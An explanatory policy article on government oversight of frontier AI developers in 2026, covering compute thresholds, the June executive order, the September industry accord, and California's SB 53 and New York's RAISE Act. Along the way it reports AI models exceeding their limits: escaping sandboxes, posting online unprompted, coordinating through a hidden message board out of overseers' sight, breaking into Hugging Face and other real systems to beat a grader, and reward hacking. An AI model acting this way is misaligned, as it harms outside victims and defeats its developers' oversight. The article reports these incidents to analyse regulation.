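# Government oversight of AI companies and the military use of AI: the regulation proposed for frontier developers

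## What governments want to oversee, and the tools they have

Government oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, agreements and official powers that states use to supervise the companies that build AI systems, and the limits states accept on their own use of AI, above all in war. In 2026 the debate centres on a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are some months behind. Most current proposals for oversight are American. Proposals for governing the companies range from voluntary agreements to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in most fields. Proposals for military AI range from full discretion for the armed forces to binding limits on weapons that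 choose their own targets.

Most proposed rules for frontier developers aim to reduce catastrophic risk, the risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Lawmakers usually have in mind that a person could use a model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, or that a model could take damaging actions nobody asked for. The difference matters for the choice of tool, because safeguards on the public version of a model do little to stop a model from causing harm while it is still inside the company.

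### From training to later use

Training has two broad parts. In pretraining, a network with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. A model can also score well by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking and companies find hard to prevent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company rolled back three days of training on one model in February after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for reward hacking or other faults. An authority could require a developer to announce a large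 training run in advance, to protect the parameters from theft, or to monitor the model's behaviour during training and report the results.

A developer may use a model inside the company (internal deployment) long before releasing it to the public. Employees use new models to write code and run experiments, so recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, would also happen during internal deployment. An authority could ask for tests before wide internal use, logs of what the model does, or regular reports to officials.

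Before release, an authority could demand a pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. It could also make the developer publish the results or wait for approval. After release, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can still tighten safeguards, cut off users or withdraw the model, and an authority can order any of those steps or require reports of accidents. But developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it. An authority therefore has to get whatever it wants from these developers before publication.

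### The tools in order of strength

The mildest tool is the voluntary commitment, in which a company promises to do something and risks little more than its reputation if it stops. US developers, for example, voluntarily let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models. Disclosure rules require a company to publish or file certain facts, such as its safety plan or its accidents, but do not dictate how it acts on them. Audit rules add an independent auditor to check a developer's safety practices or models. A duty of care requires the developer to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and a regulator or court judges whether it did. Liability makes the developer pay for harm that its model causes, in some versions even if it took every reasonable precaution.

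Licensing forbids a developer to release a model until an authority approves it. A stop order, issued by an official or a court, blocks, suspends or restricts a model. If the authority does nothing, the developer can release a model under a stop-order regime but not under licensing. A cap on development limits how much computation developers may use, or how fast they may advance, for a set time or until they meet some condition. A ban prohibits a class of systems outright.

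The ranking is rough. A stop order that takes a court months to grant may restrain a company less than the prospect of paying billions in damages, and a disclosure rule with heavy fines may restrain it more than a duty of care that nobody enforces.

### Compute thresholds

A rule for frontier models needs some test of which models it covers. Lawmakers have mostly settled on the compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which the rule applies. A standard approximation gives the amount for pretraining:

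training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token the network performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore takes

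6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is well above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and just below California's of 10²⁶. With about 4 per cent more computation, the model would exceed California's threshold too.

Regulators can apply a computation threshold before training begins, because the developer already knows the planned size of the model and the data, while nobody can yet measure what the model will be able to do. But computation is an imperfect measure of ability. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and the formula counts only that fraction. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, the total would fall to 9.6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. Better training methods reach the same ability with less computation each year, so a fixed threshold lets through models as capable as those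 it once caught. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on much of the skill with little computation. The formula also leaves out computation used after training, although a model can do more with the same parameters if it reasons for longer or runs as thousands of cooperating copies.

### The events of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. In an internal test, Anthropic had also told the model to try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated computer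 meant to contain it. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), the model got out, emailed the researcher, and then posted details of the escape online without being asked. The escape shows ability rather than disobedience because the model was told to attempt it, but the posting is harder to explain. No American law required Anthropic to restrict the model, and a less cautious company could have sold it to everyone.

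The summer's incidents went further because nobody had asked the models to escape. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the largest to May, when the company was training research models it did not intend to release. Agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, were supposed to work in isolation, but they began using an internal service for software packages as a message board, leaving notes for one another. By 26 May one agent had used the same service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the service in July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes, and restarted their cybersecurity tests, but the agents had a new message board by 8 July.

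The test, ExploitGym, requires a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. On 10 July one of them found 14 exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, then gained administrator-level control of several of its clusters. They also took over a research cluster at OpenAI before an alert on 19 July led staff to the activity. Most of the agents already had the hidden string by then, but they kept going because they had read online that the grader also checked the method of attack. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

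OpenAI called this a "warning shot". A licence for public release would not have applied, because the model behind most of the intrusion was for internal use only. A compute threshold would probably have put that model in the same class as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale that played a much smaller part. The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on conditions that a compute threshold does not measure. The worst behaviour came from agents with very large reasoning budgets, and in later tests the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround its public product. The company also had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but nobody had switched them on for these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of the monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging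 Face. One can take this as a case for binding rules or as a mistake that a company will not repeat.

OpenAI had another escape that month. A day before disclosing its role in the breach, the company said it had paused another unreleased model that had left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

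The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public repository for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by publication had not noticed the break-ins.

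In July Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on faulty test arrangements and was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped once it recognised a real target. By September it had found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, and had withdrawn the claim that the models simply believed they were in a simulation. It now pointed to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify carrying on. When researchers replayed the newest model's run from earlier points, it kept attacking in most of the replays, so its original stop may have been luck. In a simulated copy of one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two later models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The company's checks before release had not revealed any of this behaviour. Regulators who require fast disclosure of accidents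 should probably expect first reports like the one from July, which described the events accurately but got the causes wrong.

The damage so far has been far from catastrophic. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. But the incidents happened during safety tests, which companies run with safeguards removed to see what a model can do. A law that requires more testing will produce more such situations unless it also sets standards for containment. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. Anthropic notes that the model had internet access by design in that test.

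Both companies paused some training and testing. At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and Anthropic was calling for a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development across the industry.

Several senior safety staff left OpenAI over the summer, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, according to *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026). On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that within a day Senator Bernie Sanders had promised legislation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models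 behave as intended) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In an essay in *The Atlantic* in early October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, argued that a company which "has thrived by trial and error" could no longer work that way, and that AI developers should copy the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear power plants. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, also reports OpenAI's response that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and keeping its models' abilities within what it could safely manage. That same week, OpenAI had shelved a model launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

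Resignations are weak evidence about the size of the risk, because the people who leave are self-selected and sceptics suspect that talk of extinction helps make the products look powerful. They are better evidence about how the companies work, because Robinson's complaint rests partly on an incident that OpenAI itself has documented, and Hubinger had no obvious commercial reason to agree with Coxon in public.

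### Military uses

Armed forces use AI for several different jobs, which civilian AI rules generally don't cover. In analysis, software sorts satellite images, intercepted messages and reports, and people read the results before anyone acts on them. In targeting support, a system proposes or ranks targets and a person decides whether to strike, though a hurried operator may approve whatever appears on the screen. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some air-defence guns have done this against incoming missiles for decades, and the controversy is mostly about weapons that would attack people. Nuclear command covers early warning, advice to leaders and control over launch, and a single false alarm there could do more harm than any other error described here. General-purpose models from the frontier developers are most obviously useful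 for analysis and targeting support. Developers can try to limit how their models are used through their supply terms, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over such terms.

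## Voluntary agreements and the case against binding rules

The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments, the mildest tool it has, to oversee the companies that build frontier models. People who prefer this approach think a law written now would work badly and Congress would be slow to fix it, though few of them think AI is harmless.

### The case against a new law

AI changes faster than statutes do. Adam Thierer, who studies innovation policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this the pacing problem. He would rather let people build without asking permission and correct harms as they appear. European lawmakers ran into the problem with the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted systems by their intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to work those out during the negotiations, by which time ChatGPT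 was in wide use.

A law can also make the wrong practice compulsory. A cautious legislator in 2024 would probably have asked for more tests of hacking ability, and few people then would have thought to demand better containment too. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during such tests. A company can drop a bad practice within days of noticing it, but if a statute requires the practice, the company may have to continue until Congress acts.

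The Trump administration puts more emphasis on how regulation could harm the industry. It wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that AI "is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In his executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credits American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Congress has not enacted, recommends leaving AI to existing agencies and industry standards rather than creating a new body to write rules for it. Many opponents of regulation also argue that it would raise costs and help China.

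Existing law already covers many of the harms people fear from AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, asked Congress in December 2025 to punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development largely alone. Trump's June order takes the same approach. It directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, under federal laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud.

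This works well against a criminal who uses a model to break into computers, but less well for the summer's incidents. The main offences in the computer-intrusion statute require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. A victim could still sue for negligence. But a prosecution or a lawsuit comes after the damage, which is a serious drawback if the damage is an epidemic.

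Officials also know less about the technology than developers do. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, gives the best evidence for this. By late June the government had restricted two companies' newest models, and according to FAI "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. But the developers' own knowledge had gaps. OpenAI's leaders did not understand the message board their own agents were using, and Anthropic found its break-ins only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Officials' ignorance is a good reason not to let them dictate training methods, but a poor reason to oppose a duty to report accidents, since officials would learn from the reports.

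Some sceptics of regulation accept that distinction. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, opposes restricting powerful models to a few approved developers but favours measures such as incident reporting that give governments better evidence.

Another objection is that an administration can demand concessions from a developer that needs its approval before earning anything from a model. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that the demands might begin with reasonable safety measures and end with control over what models may express. It compares the result to the Chinese government's veto over AI products. The record of governments that license speech makes this worry credible.

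Congress has a familiar way to address the objection that AI changes too fast for legislation. It could pass a short statute and let an agency update the technical details. Most opponents of new rules reject that too because they don't trust the agency, so much of the disagreement is about who would have discretion over the rules.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

The June order was weaker than its earlier drafts. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the planned order, an early draft of which would have made government vetting compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump was due to sign a later draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes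 that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had reportedly raised concerns. Trump signed the order on 2 June, after his staff had cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* relays a Politico report, based on anonymous White House sources, that the administration was split into three camps. Sacks wanted as little interference as possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, which foreign adversaries might turn into weapons. Chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look, and the order largely follows their plan.

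Under the order, the government develops classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days come before the release to partners, not before public release as Newsday described, so the public could wait longer.

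Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that Trump thereby rejected an "FDA for AI", a regulator modeled on the agency that approves new medicines, while ordering the kind of official benchmark such a regulator would need.

BGR called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point", and for cybersecurity that seems fair. The NSA knows a lot about hacking, and early access gives hospitals and utilities time to fix their software before criminals get a similar model. But the tests cover only hacking ability, so the ability to help design a pathogen would not qualify a model for review. The review period is also counted back from a planned release, and the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face had no planned release.

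Choosing the partners is contentious because early access to a strong model is worth money. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in comments quoted by Tom's Hardware that giving officials a say in the choice could allow weaponisation.

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework and met the deadline of 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed to CBS News that it was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds are classified, and that the White House would not publish the framework even though it is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so at least three of the companies under review know roughly what the terms are, while a smaller competitor may not.

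There are sensible reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on purpose, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. These reasons don't apply to procedural matters, such as who decides, how long they may take, and whether a company can appeal.

On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards. It is generally friendly to the administration's efforts. Protect Democracy, a legal nonprofit, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued.

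The government replied quickly with 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Protect Democracy gave the records to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who says they reveal little except that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, quotes the group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, who calls such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and promises to keep litigating. The redactions are not evidence of abuse, but they leave nobody outside a small group able to tell whether the framework is any good.

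### The September accord

By late September the heads of several AI companies were suggesting that the industry slow down or risk losing control. On 29 September Trump brought company leaders to the White House, where he and six of them signed a one-page accord. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

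Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) carries most of the wording. Each company commits itself to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
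2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same assessment from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They accepted that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

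The accord addresses the summer's failures better than the June order does, because it covers training and models that hack without being told to. Its main weakness is that the reports go to the company's own board, and nothing in the accord requires the company to tell the government or the public what an auditor found.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recorded the participants' different reactions. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and seemed to regard the matter as settled. Huang gave the commercial argument for self-regulation: "Safety is how trust is earned." That argument is persuasive where customers can see the harm and take their business elsewhere, but the victims of the summer's break-ins were mostly outsiders, some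 of whom had not noticed.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted that he had not said what powers it would have. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence.

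The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the division of labour. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The president's science advisers will report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biology and other dual-use applications, and the control of models.

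The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. According to Stan, the force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or attempts to dodge responsibility. They named no penalty, and according to the White House, participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. The table combines the dates given in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) with the questions the commitments leave open.

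| Commitment | Date | Left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What the minimum is, and whether all six companies share it |
| Internal safety team | In place by 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can halt a training run or a release |
| External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Who counts as independent, what the auditor may see, and when the work must end |
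| Board committee | Meeting by 31 January 2027, as an aim | Whether anyone outside the company learns the result |

A company could meet every deadline by hiring an accountancy firm on 30 December, writing undemanding standards in January and holding one board meeting. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the pact carries no penalties, so a company could also miss a deadline without consequence. The least demanding commitment is also the most weakly worded, since the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

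The Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive business practices. It could in principle treat a broken safety promise the same way, but only if the promise were specific enough to show that the company had broken it. For now, a company that misses a date mainly faces embarrassment and whatever the administration might do to it by other means.

### Licensing without a statute

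Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites those other means to argue that the voluntary system is voluntary in name only. He made the argument in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and returned to it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), on the legal site Lawfare.

His case rests on the sequence of events. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on use by foreigners, but in practice the public lost all access to the models. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government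 had requested it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

Conner concedes that no single step creates a licence. But he argues that by July officials were deciding what standard a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it, without explicit authority from Congress. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so its agreement to a "request" was hardly voluntary. He imagines an administration that secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects the Democratic National Committee. In the Lawfare article he also asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The answer would matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models.

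Opponents of regulation see much the same problem. In a June post, FAI called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) by RANE, a risk-intelligence firm. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry were even yearning for Biden-style regulation.

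Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, explains the legal side of their discomfort. The order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency has to publish a draft, take comments and defend the result in court. A company can sue over a regulation it dislikes, but it mostly has to comply with an informal request from the White House.

The administration's answer is section 3(c) of the order, which disclaims licensing. Conner goes too far in calling the export controls a "stark contradiction" of that clause. Section 3(c) limits only how officials may interpret section 3, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export law. The administration can therefore truthfully say that no American developer needs a licence to release a model. But it has the power to stop a release, and a prudent company would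 not skip the voluntary review, so for the company the difference from licensing may be slight.

There is still little evidence of a settled licensing system. It comes mainly from two cases in one month, and Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. A defender of informal oversight could add that OpenAI waited only 12 days for its broad launch, and that a statutory licensing process would probably take longer. But both cases weaken the claim that declining to legislate keeps the government from interfering. In June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the result as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules", which opponents of binding rules have reason to dislike more than a statute.

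Trump's statements in the autumn do not settle the matter. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). On 29 September he signed the accord, called it "morally binding", compared it to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The same day he ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). When he announced the task force in October, he promised it would protect American lives and keep the country in the lead.

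In early November Trump moved closer to his critics, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). His opposition to binding rules had changed much less since September than his tone on the risks. The deadlines his task force agreed two weeks later were also voluntary.

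## Disclosure and outside audits

A company that misses the deadlines in Trump's accord breaks no law. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large frontier developer that breaks its own published safety plan, and supporters of disclosure rules want to extend that approach. Developers would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and report serious accidents to the government. Stronger versions would also require them to let outsiders check their work. Developers could still release a model whenever they liked.

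Disclosure rules add little work for the leading companies, which already do most of what the rules require. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it noted that publishing safety frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers. A company can meet its reporting duty with a system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model.

Disclosure also gives governments knowledge they would need to write stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that responds too early may entrench a bad policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. A duty to report does little harm if the fears turn out to be exaggerated, and it will give officials a better idea of what to require if they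 don't.

A statute can also make a promise enforceable. A developer can quietly drop a voluntary commitment when a rival is about to overtake it, but SB 53 requires it to follow its published framework or change it publicly. Officials also have little to bargain with under a pure disclosure law, because they can't use it to hold up a product. That should appeal to anyone who disliked the informal pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

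### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener and asked a group of experts for advice. Their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the civil fines fall on large developers. A start-up that trained such a model with investors' money but had revenue below the threshold would have to report accidents, but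 would face no civil fine for failing to do so.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

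A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks. It must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what precautions follow, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from internal use. The law lets the company choose its own policy on each topic. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it can weaken a promise up to 30 days before explaining why.

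A frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law counts a model as deployed only when third parties can use it, so the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face would not have needed such a report. For models it uses internally, a large developer instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months, and the public can't obtain these summaries.

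Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Stealing a model's parameters, tampering with them, or losing control of a model counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

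SB 53 may not have required a report of the Hugging Face break-in, the most serious known accident of the year. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The attorney general could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI when they used a software service as a message board, but the company would have a credible defence.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An employer may not punish covered employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. The new protection doesn't extend to public warnings like the posts Jacob Coxon wrote when he left Anthropic. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal,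 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports to their directors every quarter.

Only the attorney general can seek a fine, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. False statements about catastrophic risk can also lead to a fine, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

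SB 53's main weakness, as ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out, is that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. It has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to ARI, Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough".

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Both laws use the same thresholds for computation and revenue and require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

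A developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, so it can't wait until it has finished investigating. Some of these early reports will be wrong, as Anthropic's first account of its own incidents was, but officials can ask for corrections.

The act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office and help fund it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees rely on New York's general labour law, which protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety.

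### SB 53's first year and the ASSURE Act

There is still little evidence on how well SB 53 works. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027, and the state's technology department must advise the legislature on whether to change the thresholds. The Carnegie study, published in November 2026, is mainly a guide to implementing the law. It notes that during the law's first year models exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission, so risks that had been hypothetical were now documented. It also credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

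The study calls the law "a critical first step" and recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. The recommendation about incidents corresponds to the gap in SB 53's definition. Several people who worked on the study have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services. The move to the state office is good for California, but the moves also suggest that independent auditors would have to come from a small pool of people.

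At the end of August, California's legislature approved SB 813, a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to MLex (2026). On 7 December, the first day of the new session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would place outside evaluators inside the leading companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses the bill and describes it as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement".

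AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's figure. Washenko (2026) adds in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill extends the rules to more companies and to model development.

Last summer, an embedded evaluator with access to both the OpenAI team that noticed odd behaviour in May and the leaders who handled the July outage might have connected the behaviour to the outage. The evaluator would have to be independent and competent, which is hard to guarantee. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, but banks still get into trouble.

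Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author of the bill, and Attorney General Rob Bonta, who would enforce much of it, is a co-sponsor. Mowshowitz also lists sympathetic remarks from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though their remarks don't commit the companies.

### The European Union

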